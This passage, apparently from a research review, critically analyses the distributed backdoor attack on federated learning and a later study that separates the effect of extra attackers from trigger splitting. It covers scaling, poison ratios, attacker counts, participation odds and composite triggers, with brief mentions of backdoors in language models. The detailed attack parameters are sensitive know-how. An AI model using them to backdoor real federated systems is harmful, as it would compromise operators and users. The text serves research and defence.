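In the single-shot schedule, the attackers therefore build the backdoor in sequence. The first replaces the global model with one that has learned the first bar. Honest clients train this model for a round, and then the second attacker adds the second bar to the result and replaces the global model again. By round 18, the attackers have replaced the model four times. The four pieces accumulate in the same weights, much as they would if one client trained on them in turn, whereas the multi-shot schedule combines them in a single average.

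### What the comparison held equal

To make the comparison fair, Xie and colleagues gave both attacks about the same number of trigger pixels in the training data. On MNIST, the single attacker stamps 16 pixels onto each of 20 images per batch, for a total of 320. Each of the four DBA attackers stamps four pixels onto each of 20 images, so together they also stamp 320. The match isn't exact because the clients' datasets differ, and DBA's total was 96.4% of the single attacker's on MNIST and about 99% on the other three datasets.

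The comparison did not use equal numbers of attackers. DBA had four malicious clients on the image datasets and three on LOAN, while the centralized attack had one. In every multi-shot round on the image datasets, four of the ten updates that the server averaged were malicious under DBA, compared with one under the centralized attack. In the single-shot runs, DBA submitted four scaled updates and the single attacker submitted one. Both attacks changed 320 pixels per set of batches, but DBA spread them over 80 images and the single attacker over 20. A better result for DBA could therefore come from the split, the extra attackers and poisoned images, or both.

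### Results

In the multi-shot experiments, DBA's ASR stayed above the single attacker's on all four datasets. It also rose faster and, on MNIST, ended higher. Xie and colleagues present these results as curves and give few numbers.

DBA was also more effective in every test with less regular triggers. The researchers split the ICLR conference logo into its four letters and tested it on all three image datasets. For Tiny-ImageNet, they also split the glasses trigger of Chen and colleagues into four parts, using white, black and purple versions. These tests show that the result does not depend on rectangular bars. However, they also used the multi-shot schedule, with all the attackers in every round, so they leave the question of attacker numbers open.

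The full trigger worked even though no client had trained on it. It worked better than any of the pieces that the clients had trained on, and its ASR rose faster. The success of the individual pieces kept increasing during the attack on LOAN, but not on MNIST or Tiny-ImageNet, where the full trigger still succeeded. In one example, the poisoned MNIST model still classified a 4 correctly with any one of the trigger's four bars on it, but classified it as a 2 when all four were present. A test of one piece can therefore miss a working backdoor.

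When Xie and colleagues tested individual pieces of the trigger on the model poisoned with the full trigger, the attack success rate was low. They took this as a sign that the centralized attack is inefficient. But an attacker who plans to use the full trigger doesn't need its pieces to work separately.

In the single-shot experiments, both attacks reached a high ASR on every dataset as soon as they were complete, but DBA's ASR fell more slowly during the honest training that followed. On MNIST, DBA still had an ASR of 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the single attacker. DBA's full trigger also stayed effective longer than any of its pieces.

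The difference of 68 percentage points is large, especially since honest clients had trained for six rounds between the first DBA attacker's turn and the single attacker's update. But DBA had also replaced the global model four times, and Xie and colleagues give no range over repeated runs. The figures are good evidence that four attackers with one piece of the trigger each can plant a backdoor that lasts longer than one attacker's. They can't show that the same four attackers would have done worse with the full trigger.

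On CIFAR-10, the single attacker's ASR fell immediately after the attack and then slowly rose again, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found. The size of DBA's lead depends on when one measures it, because the single attacker looks weaker during this dip than it does later.

### Piece size and poison ratio

Xie and colleagues then changed one setting at a time under the single-shot schedule. They measured ASR and clean accuracy in the round when the last attacker submitted its update, and again later, for example after 40 rounds on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet and after 90 on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of these tests involve DBA alone, so they show which settings suit DBA but seldom whether an attack with the full trigger would respond differently. The position of the pieces and the gap between them both affected the results.

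Widening the pieces raised the ASR, both immediately and later, until further widening made little difference. On MNIST, single-pixel pieces were too small, and DBA's ASR was low. The single attacker's ASR with the corresponding four-pixel trigger also dropped below 10% within four rounds. Gu and colleagues' single-pixel trigger had worked almost perfectly, but no honest client trained their network afterwards. In federated learning, honest clients' later training can erase a trigger that is easy to learn but faint.

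When Xie and colleagues raised the poison ratio from 1 to 64 poisoned examples per batch, the attack success rate first rose and then fell. More poisoned examples train the backdoor more effectively, but they leave fewer ordinary examples to maintain the model's accuracy. If the ratio is too high, the attacker scales up a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs, and the global model takes on its faults along with the backdoor.

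The damage was greatest when the attackers poisoned the whole batch. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the global model had to relearn its normal task, and its accuracy was back to normal when measured after 90 and 40 rounds respectively. On MNIST, the model never recovered during the test and labeled every image a 2, which gave an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of about 10%. This model has no real backdoor, because it gives the same answer with or without the trigger, but the attack would look perfect by ASR alone.

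DBA's ASR remained stable on all three image datasets when Xie and colleagues varied how much the mix of classes differed between clients. In these multi-shot tests with ordinary averaging, the Dirichlet parameter α ranged from 0.08, which gives clients very different mixes, to 10, which gives them similar ones.

### Scaling strength

A larger scaling factor made the backdoor stronger and more persistent. On CIFAR-10, the initial ASR was above 90% and hardly changed once the factor exceeded 40, which corresponds to an effective scale of 0.4. An attacker who cares only about immediate success can therefore scale much less than full replacement requires, but larger factors still helped the backdoor survive the following 90 rounds.

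A larger scale factor can reduce clean accuracy in the round of the attack. The image models lost more accuracy the more complex their networks were, while the LOAN model, a simple network of three fully connected layers, lost none. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell to 2.75% at a scale factor of 110. Random guessing among its 200 classes would be right 0.5% of the time, so the model was temporarily almost useless.

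Xie and colleagues attribute this to the number of weights that scaling disturbs in a complex network. The extreme skew of the Tiny-ImageNet data may also have contributed, since an attacker probably had examples of only a few classes. A model trained for ten passes on so few classes is likely to forget many of the others, and at an effective scale of 1.1 the server applies slightly more than the full change from that training. The experiment varied the dataset, the network and the skew of the data together, so it can't separate these explanations.

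Xie and colleagues expect clean accuracy to return to normal after a few rounds of honest training. Until then, a server that tests each new global model on ordinary images would immediately detect a collapse like the one on Tiny-ImageNet, even if secure aggregation hid the individual updates. They used a factor of 100 on images and 30 on LOAN, which they found easier to attack, in the rest of their single-shot ablations.

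### Time between attackers

The last setting is the poison interval, the number of rounds from one attacker's turn to the next. It is 2 in the main MNIST experiment. With an interval of 0, all the attackers submit their scaled updates in the same round, which worked badly on every dataset and destroyed the model's clean accuracy. Each update is already large enough to replace the global model, so four at once push it up to four times too far in any direction they share. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Xie and colleagues did not divide the scaling among attackers in the same round.

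Very long intervals can also weaken the attack, because training by honest clients may erase the first pieces before the last one arrives. On LOAN and MNIST, the attack worked best at an intermediate interval, but on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, varying the interval from 1 to 50 rounds made little difference. At an interval of 50, the fourth attacker acts 150 rounds after the first.

Xie and colleagues may be right that the early pieces last a long time and still contribute to the full trigger, but the measurement doesn't establish it. The full trigger contains the newest piece as well as the old ones, and on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet it had succeeded in the multi-shot tests even when some pieces were weak. A high ASR after a long interval could therefore be due more to the last piece than to the first. Testing the trigger without the oldest pieces would have shown whether they still contributed.

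Xie and colleagues also see the interval as an advantage over the single attacker, because DBA's attackers can wait for the global model to converge again before adding the next piece of the trigger. But a single client that the server selects several times could wait in the same way. In an appendix, they let the single attacker inject as often as DBA, with fewer poisoned examples each time, and the results were mixed.

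## Whether the gain comes from the split or from extra attackers

DBA's main comparison changed both the trigger and the number of attackers, so it can't show which change produced the gain. Separating their effects requires a third attack, in which four clients all train on the full trigger.

### DBA's test with equal injections

Xie and colleagues ran a related test in their appendix. They kept the single-shot schedule but let the single attacker submit as many scaled updates as all the DBA attackers together, four on the image datasets and three on LOAN. To keep the attacker's total poisoned data unchanged, they reduced the amount used for each update, in two ways.

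One way was to lower the single attacker's poison ratio. On MNIST, the single attacker poisoned 5 images in each batch of 64, while each DBA attacker poisoned 20. The numbers were 1 and 4 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and 3 and 9 on LOAN. DBA did better on LOAN and MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the two harder image datasets, one client with the full trigger and a quarter of the poison ratio did better than four clients that each had a piece of the trigger.

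Xie and colleagues link this result to the size of the networks. They had already found that scaling disturbs complex networks more than simple ones, so they expect four scaled updates to have a larger effect on the networks used for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. But DBA also injects four scaled updates, so its advantage in the main experiments could come from the same effect.

The other way was to keep the poison ratio the same and let the single attacker use only a quarter of its dataset for each update. DBA's backdoor then lasted longer on all three image datasets. But this also removed three quarters of the single attacker's clean images. If the number of passes over the data stayed the same, the single attacker trained for a quarter as many steps per update, which may be why its backdoor faded sooner.

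Xie and colleagues caution that the test with the lower poison ratio is not entirely fair, because one client attacks four times while each DBA client attacks only once. This difference matters when estimating how many clients an attacker needs. But because the number of injections is equal, the test is fairer than the main comparison for judging the split itself. It still lacks a comparison with four separate clients that each hold the full trigger.

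### What later studies compared

Later work did not fill the gap. Lian and colleagues searched three databases in November 2026, followed citations, and examined nineteen studies of backdoors that several clients plant together. None of them compared a split trigger with a full trigger delivered by the same attackers. Several matched the number of trigger pixels, as the DBA paper had, but not the number of attackers. A study of backdoors in graph data came closer, but it compared two or three attackers who had pieces of the trigger with one who had the whole trigger. Twelve of the nineteen studies did not report any period of training with only honest clients after the attack, so they can't support a claim about persistence either.

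The audit is incomplete because Lian and colleagues could not obtain the full text of eight other relevant reports, one of which might contain the missing comparison.

Researchers also routinely test new defences and attacks against DBA. Lian and colleagues checked fifteen papers that did this, all published at major security and machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Four didn't give the number of clients running DBA, and eight didn't say whether those clients joined every round or only when selected. Only one stated whether it scaled DBA's updates. One paper deliberately included a full-trigger attack with the same number of attackers, and three more had such an attack somewhere in their set-up, but none presented it as a comparison with DBA. Lian and colleagues chose the papers by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

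### Separating the two effects

Lian and colleagues then ran the missing comparison. They fixed four clients as the ones the attacker controls and tested three versions of the attack, which they call arms:

- In arm A, one of the four trains on the full trigger and the other three behave honestly.
- In arm B, all four train on the full trigger.
- In arm C, each of the four trains on one piece, as in DBA.

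The difference in attack success rate between B and A is the resource effect, the gain from adding attackers. The difference between C and B is the composition effect, the gain or loss from splitting the trigger among the same attackers. DBA originally compared C with A, so the difference it measured is the sum of the two effects.

The runs are paired, so within each repetition all three arms use the same clients, data division and sequence of client selections. Chance variation in any of these therefore affects every arm alike. The set-up otherwise resembles DBA's multi-shot image experiments, with the same compact trigger of four short bars and unscaled updates. The attack lasts 200 rounds under random participation and 20 under forced participation, followed in both cases by 100 rounds of honest training.

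Lian and colleagues define an attacker's budget as five quantities so that they can state exactly what each comparison holds equal. These are the number of malicious clients, the number of malicious updates they submit (U), the number of poisoned examples used to produce those updates (P), the total weight of those updates in the server's averages (Ω), and the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned examples (Q).

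Splitting a trigger makes it impossible to match all five. Q equals P multiplied by the number of trigger pixels on each poisoned image, and an attacker with one of four pieces stamps only a quarter of the pixels. On MNIST, one batch from each attacker gives the following totals:

| Attack | Malicious updates | Poisoned images | Pixels per image | Total trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one attacker, full trigger | 1 | 20 | 16 | 320 |
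| B: four attackers, full trigger | 4 | 80 | 16 | 1,280 |
| C: four attackers, pieces | 4 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| B with a quarter of the poisoned images | 4 | 20 | 16 | 320 |

C has the same number of updates and poisoned images as B, but only a quarter of B's pixels. Cutting B's poisoned images to a quarter makes the pixel counts equal, but C then has four times as many poisoned images as B. The DBA paper compared C with A, and those two match only in the last column.

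Lian and colleagues ran both kinds of matching and treat the one with equal updates and images as the main one. That seems the better choice for the threat model, because an attacker with full control of its clients can stamp as many pixels as it likes but has to compromise another client or wait for another selection to submit more updates.

### Adding attackers

These are the mean attack success rates, in percent, under random participation. The first figure in each cell is from the end of the attack, and the second is from 100 honest rounds later.

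| Dataset and network | A: one attacker | B: four, full trigger | C: four, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7 → 81.6 | 99.3 → 97.5 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 41.5 → 18.4 | 92.0 → 67.3 | 36.0 → 29.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9 → 62.3 | 97.8 → 96.1 | 99.4 → 98.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 29.9 → 19.0 | 94.4 → 79.3 | 40.6 → 25.3 |
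| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 → 17.2 | 87.0 → 53.2 | 86.4 → 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 → 23.7 | 81.1 → 60.8 | 75.4 → 44.3 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, attackers who each used a piece of the trigger finished 35 percentage points ahead of a single attacker. Four attackers who each used the full trigger did just as well, and their backdoor lasted longer. The DBA paper compared only the first two setups, which would make the 35-point gain look like an effect of the split.

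In Lian and colleagues' tests, adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every repetition of every configuration, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gain came from tests that compared 14 attackers with one. With four attackers, the largest average gain was 64.6 points. The smallest gains came where the single attacker already did well, as on MNIST with a fully connected network.

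The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the main experiment, each attacker made the same number of passes over its data in all three arms, and Lian and colleagues chose that number based on B's performance. They did not tune it separately for A, so a single attacker that trained for longer might have narrowed the gap.

Adding attackers also strengthened the attack in some other studies, but not in all of them. *FedGraph* (2026) tested a backdoor in the federated fine-tuning of large language models. With plain averaging, the attack success rate was 13.3% with one compromised client, 15.3% with two and 72.6% with three. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) raised the share of compromised clients on Tiny-ImageNet from 10% to 15% and 25%, and its backdoor became stronger and more persistent. However, *A Client-level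 Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* found only modest differences in a sentiment-analysis task when the share of attackers rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% of 5,600 clients, for both data poisoning and model replacement.

Adding attackers changes more than one part of the attack budget, because four clients also submit four times as many updates as one. A single attacker can succeed without a split trigger if it takes part often enough. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a single attacker with eight different 24-pixel triggers, one at a time. When the attacker submitted one unscaled update, the backdoor worked on an average of 0.35% of MNIST images and 1.68% of CIFAR-10 images. When it took part in every round for 200 rounds, still without scaling, the averages were 97.2% and 85.9%.

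### Splitting among the same attackers

The composition effect was smaller and went in both directions. On CIFAR-10, attackers using pieces of the trigger nearly matched those using the full trigger while the attack lasted, but their backdoor faded faster. After 100 honest rounds under random participation, they trailed by 9.6 points on ResNet-18 and 16.5 on VGG-11. On the fully connected networks, attackers using pieces did better than those using the full trigger by 0.2 to 12.5 points.

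The results on the small convolutional networks seem to contradict this, because there the split lowered attack success by as much as 56.1 points. But the averages don't show that the pieces produced a strong backdoor in some repetitions and almost none in others. Lian and colleagues attribute this to their choice of training length, which was the smallest number of passes at which B reached an attack success rate of 90%. On these networks that was two passes. An attacker with a quarter of the trigger has a fainter pattern to teach and may need more passes.

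When they raised the number of passes to six for both arms, the penalty disappeared. On Fashion-MNIST, the split led by 0.8 points at the end of the attack and 4.9 after 100 rounds. On MNIST, it led by a little under 2 points at the end of the attack and 8.7 after the honest rounds, although the later difference ranged from −21.9 to +21.3 in single repetitions. Xie and colleagues had given their MNIST attackers ten passes, so DBA's original settings avoided this problem. A study that gives DBA attackers only a couple of passes may be measuring undertraining.

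Lian and colleagues put the composition effect between −16.5 and +18.5 points, counting only comparisons in which they regard both arms as equally tuned. The 18.5-point gain came from a version with the trigger pieces in the four corners of the image. The largest gain with DBA's compact trigger was 12.5 points.

B and the split were not quite equally tuned on CIFAR-10. Lian and colleagues chose six passes by testing B alone, and B was still improving slightly at that point. They didn't try the split at any other value. Since longer training helped the pieces on the small networks, it might also reduce their deficit on CIFAR-10.

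The split does better when the comparison matches pixels, as expected, because B then has to give up three quarters of its poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attackers with pieces were 5.8 points ahead of this reduced version of B at the end of the attack, and ahead in all five repetitions. After 100 honest rounds they were 1.5 points behind on average, though ahead in some repetitions. So even under the DBA paper's own standard for a fair comparison, the compact split showed no lasting advantage on CIFAR-10 once the number of attackers was equal.

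### DBA's scaled attack, repeated

The main experiment used unscaled updates, but DBA's best-known evidence of persistence comes from the single-shot schedule, so Lian and colleagues also reproduced that schedule on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. In rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, attackers submitted updates that were each scaled enough to replace the global model. In a fourth arm, A4, one client with the full trigger submitted all four updates.

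Every arm reached an attack success rate between 90% and 98% after the last injection, so any difference had to appear later. After 100 honest rounds, the four attackers with pieces of the trigger retained 8.5 points more than one attacker that had injected once. This reproduces DBA's reported advantage. But the same four attackers with the full trigger retained 22.8 points more than that single attacker, and they outperformed the attackers with pieces in every repetition, by 12.8 points on average.

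On this dataset, the single client that injected four times finished 6.1 points behind the four clients with the full trigger. Combining the two averages puts it about 6.7 points ahead of the distributed attack, in which the four clients had pieces of the trigger. The number of injections therefore explains most of the gain, and neither the pieces nor the separate clients were necessary for it. The remaining 6.1 points could come from the variety in four clients' data, but they could also be noise, since there were only five repetitions and A4 was ahead in some of them.

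This agrees with the appendix of the DBA paper, where the single attacker with repeated injections and a lower poison ratio also outperformed DBA on CIFAR-10. The question remains open for MNIST, because Lian and colleagues did not repeat the scaled attack on that dataset. That attack produced DBA's most striking result for persistence, and in the appendix test DBA stayed ahead even when the single attacker injected four times, though with fewer poisoned images. Lian and colleagues also used different learning rates from the DBA paper, and one of their single-attacker runs failed numerically, so comparisons with the single attacker use four repetitions.

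Each configuration has five repetitions. If an effect didn't exist, all five differences would still share a sign one time in sixteen, so a single configuration is weak evidence. The resource effect is convincing because it had the same sign in all 30 combinations of dataset, network, participation and measurement time, even if those combinations are not independent. The composition effect did not have the same sign in all of them.

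Lian and colleagues fixed the settings of the main experiment before running the repetitions they report. They designed the remaining 365 of their 875 runs after they knew the main results, and call those runs exploratory. These include the scaled attack, the longer training on small networks, the pixel matching and the corner placement. All the experiments use small image patches as triggers, with either plain federated averaging or standard defences, so they don't show whether splitting helps with other kinds of trigger.

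### How often attackers meet

Since the number of malicious updates matters so much, a great deal depends on how often the server selects the attackers. As *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) points out, random selection makes the number of attackers in a round follow a hypergeometric distribution, the one that describes drawing from a group without putting anyone back. With 100 clients, ten selected and four attackers, the probability that a round contains exactly j attackers is

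P(j) = C(4, j) · C(96, 10 − j) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

For all four attackers to appear together, each in turn has to take one of the remaining places:

10/100 × 9/99 × 8/98 × 7/97 ≈ 0.000054

That is about 0.005%. The probability that the server selects none of them is

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 ≈ 0.652

so a round contains at least one attacker about 35% of the time. It contains exactly one 30% of the time, two 4.6% and three 0.3%. In other words, 86% of the rounds with any attacker have only one.

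In DBA's multi-shot experiments, all four trigger pieces entered the same average in every round. Under random selection, they almost always arrive separately. It takes about 20 rounds on average for all four attackers to take part at least once, and by then the server would have received 20 updates from each if they had been forced to participate in every round. In an attack lasting 300 rounds, the chance that all four are ever selected in the same round is about 1.6%.

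Attackers who each use the full trigger are selected just as irregularly as attackers who split it, but any one of them can reinforce the whole backdoor. With a split trigger, a selected attacker reinforces only its own piece while honest training weakens the others.

*BackFed*, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, compares split and full triggers under such conditions, with malicious clients attacking whenever the server happens to select them during a 300-round window. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger never rose above 46.1% and finished about 20 points behind the full one, which stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack ended. The gap was much wider on FEMNIST, where the split trigger reached 0.2% and the full one 65.2%.

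Dao and colleagues say that their result directly contradicts the DBA paper, and they attribute it to the loss of synchronized participation. But they changed the comparison as well as how clients were selected. Xie and colleagues compared several attackers with one, while Dao and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of attackers. Their benchmark therefore measures something close to the composition effect, which can be negative even if DBA beats a single attacker.

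Lian and colleagues tested the attack with randomly selected attackers and with all four joining every round, which gives some indication of how much synchronization matters. On VGG-11, the split trigger trailed the full trigger after the honest rounds by 16.5 points with random selection and by 7.7 when all four attacked together. On ResNet-18, the deficits were 9.6 and 6.0 points. Attacking together seems to help the split trigger, as Dao and colleagues argue, but it didn't give it a clear lead over the full trigger on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the attack lasted 200 rounds with random selection and only 20 with all four attackers.

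Synchronization alone is unlikely to explain the near-total failure on FEMNIST. That experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and Lian and colleagues found that such networks failed to learn pieces of the trigger when the attackers trained too briefly. *BackFed*'s FEMNIST result may have the same cause, and a test with more local training would show whether it does.

### How many attackers are realistic

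DBA's four attackers among 100 clients make up 4% of the population. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that shares of this order are unrealistic for large systems. They note that some attack studies assume control of up to 25% of clients, which would mean 250 million devices for Google's keyboard app, Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. By the same calculation, DBA's 4% would be 40 million devices.

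The team tested much smaller shares of malicious clients, 0.1% when attackers could only poison data and 0.01% when they could also manipulate updates. With plain averaging, data poisoning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and manipulated updates lowered it to 82.9%. On FEMNIST, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% with data poisoning and to 73.4% with manipulated updates. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, robust aggregation kept the drop in accuracy below one percentage point in most settings, and simple norm clipping protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did.

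These experiments concern untargeted poisoning, which aims to make a model worse on every input, so their results don't carry over directly to backdoors. An untargeted attacker has to overcome honest clients training on the same inputs, whereas a pixel trigger doesn't appear in honest clients' data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction attack worked against an undefended server with the same tiny share of clients, because model replacement needs an attacker to be selected only once.

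The argument about numbers does apply to attacks that need several clients at once. Suppose the server selects 100 clients per round from a very large population in which 0.01% are compromised. About one round in 100 would include an attacker, and the server would select four together about once in 2.5 billion rounds. DBA's multi-shot schedule could not occur by chance under these conditions. The single-shot schedule needs only one selection per attacker, but the trigger pieces could arrive hundreds of rounds apart.

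Shejwalkar and colleagues separately consider small federations, in which up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, train a model together. If all of them join every round, forced participation is part of the system's normal operation, and four of 51 members could conceivably conspire. They consider manipulated updates unlikely in this setting, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective there, again in tests of untargeted attacks.

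Compromising real devices is difficult, so later papers proposed easier ways to add attackers. In *MPAF* (2022), another untargeted attack, the attacker registers fake clients with the system. Adding fake clients equal to 10% of the number of genuine ones reduced the accuracy of a model trained on the Purchase dataset by 32%, even though the server used a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values for each weight.

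*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates the cost of attacks that use fake clients and compromised devices. In a simulated system with 3,400 genuine clients and norm clipping, making 10% of all clients fake required 378 fake clients, cost $378, and lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Raising the share to 30% cost $1,458 and lowered accuracy by 17.0 points. Combining fake clients with a few compromised devices made little difference. With four compromised devices and a total malicious share of 10%, the attack cost $400 and lowered accuracy by 4.1 points.

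If attackers can buy clients for about a dollar each, controlling several percent of them looks feasible in a system with a few thousand users. On Gboard, however, 1% would mean around ten million fake accounts. The estimates also depend on the server accepting new clients without much checking.

Fake clients have no users and therefore no natural data to train on, which makes it harder to plant a backdoor while keeping ordinary accuracy intact. *DarkFed* (2024) accepts that real attackers often control 1% of clients or fewer and concludes that existing backdoor attacks are impractical at that level. Its own attack uses emulated clients without any data from the main task, and its results are comparable to those of leading attacks that do use such data. Easily created clients of this kind would let an attacker submit more updates, which strengthened the backdoor in Lian and colleagues' experiments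 whether or not the trigger was split.

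## What the model learns from trigger pieces, and why placement matters

A DBA model that misclassifies images with all four bars could have learned one composite trigger that works only when every piece is present, or several separate triggers that each work to some extent alone. The full trigger can succeed equally often in both cases, so researchers have to test smaller combinations of pieces to tell them apart.

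If the backdoor needs every piece, a defender can disable it by making the model ignore one of them, but if the pieces work separately, the others can still activate it.

### Necessary composition

Lian and colleagues call the first possibility necessary composition. A model shows it if

ASR(all pieces) ≥ τ and ASR(S) ≤ ε for every smaller combination S

They set τ to 80% and ε to 20%. Pieces are independently effective if at least one reaches 80% alone. A model shows partial composition if its full trigger works but it fits neither description.

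A trigger in four pieces has 14 smaller combinations: four single pieces, six pairs and four sets of three. These invented success rates show how three models with equally good full triggers can differ:

| Pieces on the image | Necessary composition | Partial composition | Independently effective pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single piece | 3% | 45% | 88% |
| Best pair | 7% | 70% | 93% |
| Best set of three | 15% | 88% | 95% |
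| All four | 95% | 95% | 95% |

### Heat maps and decision trees

Three kinds of evidence from Xie and colleagues fit the composite reading. The first is that single pieces have a lower ASR than the full trigger.

The second comes from Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a given class. Xie and colleagues applied it to the handwritten 4 that the poisoned MNIST model misread when all four bars were present but read correctly with any single bar. The heat map did not highlight the corner containing a single bar, but when all four were present, the highlighted area moved to the trigger. An 8 and a 5 gave the same result.

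These heat maps show that some images need more than one bar, but three digits are too few to show how common such images are. Xie and colleagues didn't make maps for pairs or sets of three bars, so these digits might have needed only two. The model came from round 16, six rounds after the attack began, and the pieces may not yet have reached their full effect by then.

The third kind of evidence is a soft decision tree, a simpler model trained to imitate the network's predictions. Each branching point uses a weighted sum of the input features to choose a branch, so large learned weights mark influential features. Xie and colleagues built trees from clean and poisoned networks for MNIST and LOAN, with about 90% accuracy on both the ordinary task and the backdoor. In the poisoned MNIST tree, the trigger area had much more influence than in the clean one, and the first branching point sent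 triggered images down the wrong branch.

For LOAN, Xie and colleagues ranked all 91 features by their weight at the first branch and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100. The six trigger features scored between 1 and 8 in the clean model and between 28 and 82 in the poisoned one. When the researchers also accounted for each record's values, the six features scored at least 91 in the poisoned model on records with the trigger, but at most 34 on clean records.

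All six features clearly mattered to the poisoned model, but both readings predict this. A branching point that adds up its inputs can respond to one strong piece or to several weak ones, and Xie and colleagues did not report which smaller combinations were enough to change the tree's decision.

### Testing the pieces separately

In their paired experiment, Lian and colleagues gave the same four attackers either trigger pieces or the full trigger. They then measured the ASR of all 15 combinations of pieces, including the full trigger, in the resulting models. Each dataset and network had ten split-trained models, five with random participation and five with forced participation. The table shows how many models fell into each category at the end of the attack. For models whose full trigger reached an ASR of at least 50%, the last two columns give the median of the best single piece's ASR as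 a percentage of the full trigger's.

| Dataset and network | A piece works alone | Partial composition | Full trigger below 80% | Best piece, split-trained | Best piece, trained on full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 8 | 2 | 0 | 86% | 4% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3 | 0 | 7 | 94% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 1 | 9 | 0 | 69% | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 2 | 3 | 5 | 73% | 16% |
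| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 88% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 89% | 30% |
| All | 19 | 24 | 17 | 86% | 19% |

No model needed all four pieces. In every model, at least one incomplete combination worked on more than 20% of images, so none met the strict definition of a composite trigger. The full trigger's ASR exceeded that of the best single piece by a median of only 13.2 percentage points in split-trained models, compared with 76.0 points in models trained on the full trigger. Training on the full trigger therefore came closer to producing a composite trigger than DBA did.

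The counts depend on the 80% threshold. On VGG-11, no piece reached it, although the best piece was typically 89% as effective as the full trigger. If the full trigger's ASR is 85%, such a piece has an ASR of about 76%, just short of the threshold. The percentages in the last two columns are more informative here, but they describe only the best of four pieces, and the other three may be much weaker.

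The results of Xie and colleagues are mostly compatible with this. Both groups found that the full trigger works better than any piece, and Xie and colleagues emphasise that *some* pieces can stay weak, which doesn't rule out a strong one. Their heat maps are also compatible with pieces that work separately. Suppose each bar adds two points in favor of the digit 2. An image that the model would misread after one extra point needs only one bar, while an image that requires seven points needs all four. A few images that need all four bars would produce the heat maps in the DBA paper, even if one bar were enough for most images.

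The results on MNIST are harder to reconcile. Xie and colleagues also used a small convolutional network, but the success of their individual pieces did not keep rising during the attack. In Lian and colleagues' tests, only three of the ten models of this type learned the backdoor well, but all three had a piece that worked alone. The two groups used different learning rates and numbers of training passes, and neither tested whether these settings explain the difference.

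*More is Better (Mostly)*, a 2022 study of graph networks, also supports the second reading. It found single pieces nearly as effective as the full trigger on two of three datasets. However, Lian and colleagues checked fifteen papers for their use of DBA, and none reported whether individual pieces still worked.

### Training a model to need every piece

DBA's training does little to make the model require the full trigger. Each attacker labels images carrying its own bar as the target class, which trains the model to predict that class from one bar alone. No client has images that carry a bar and keep their correct label. The model could still come to require the full trigger if averaging weakened each bar's effect so much that only the bars together changed the prediction, but the attackers' objective does not encourage this.

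Attacks meant to require several trigger parts also train the model on incomplete triggers. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) hides trigger words in different parts of a prompt. Its training data include "negative" samples that contain only some of the words and are paired with the normal output, so the model learns not to react to an incomplete set.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines a trigger word with a minimum input length. The training data cover all four cases (neither condition, the word alone, the length alone, and both), and only examples that meet both conditions have the malicious output. The model can still rely mainly on the word because it is the stronger signal, so the attacker also chooses training examples near the minimum length.

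Image models can learn such a rule too. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) puts a trigger in each of an image's three colour channels. With all three triggers present, the average ASR was 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and 89.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, while a trigger in only one channel did not activate the backdoor. *A4O* (2025) uses special training modes to make a backdoor respond only when all its components are present.

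A DBA attacker could not just add negative samples for its own piece, because their correct labels would contradict its poisoned examples. To teach the model to ignore one bar but respond to all four, the attacker would also need images with the full trigger. The attack would then lose its defining feature, that no client trains on the full trigger.

### Location and gap

Where the pieces are on the image can matter as much as how many there are. Using the scaled single-shot schedule, Xie and colleagues moved the whole group of bars diagonally from the top left corner through the centre, then down the right edge to the bottom corner. On MNIST, the ASR followed a U-shaped curve, high near the corners and low in the middle. After 40 rounds of honest training, the ASR was 91.57% with the trigger in the top left corner and 1.45% with it in the centre. (The paper labels these figures "main accuracy",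 but they appear to be ASRs, because the surrounding discussion is about the backdoor and random guessing would give a clean accuracy of about 10%.) On Tiny-ImageNet, only the later ASR followed this pattern.

According to Xie and colleagues, the main object is usually in the middle of the image, so honest clients keep training the model on those pixels and overwrite a backdoor placed there. Their LOAN results fit this explanation. A trigger made of six features that mattered little to the clean model still had an ASR of 85.72% after 20 rounds, while the ASR of a trigger made of six important features had fallen to 0%.

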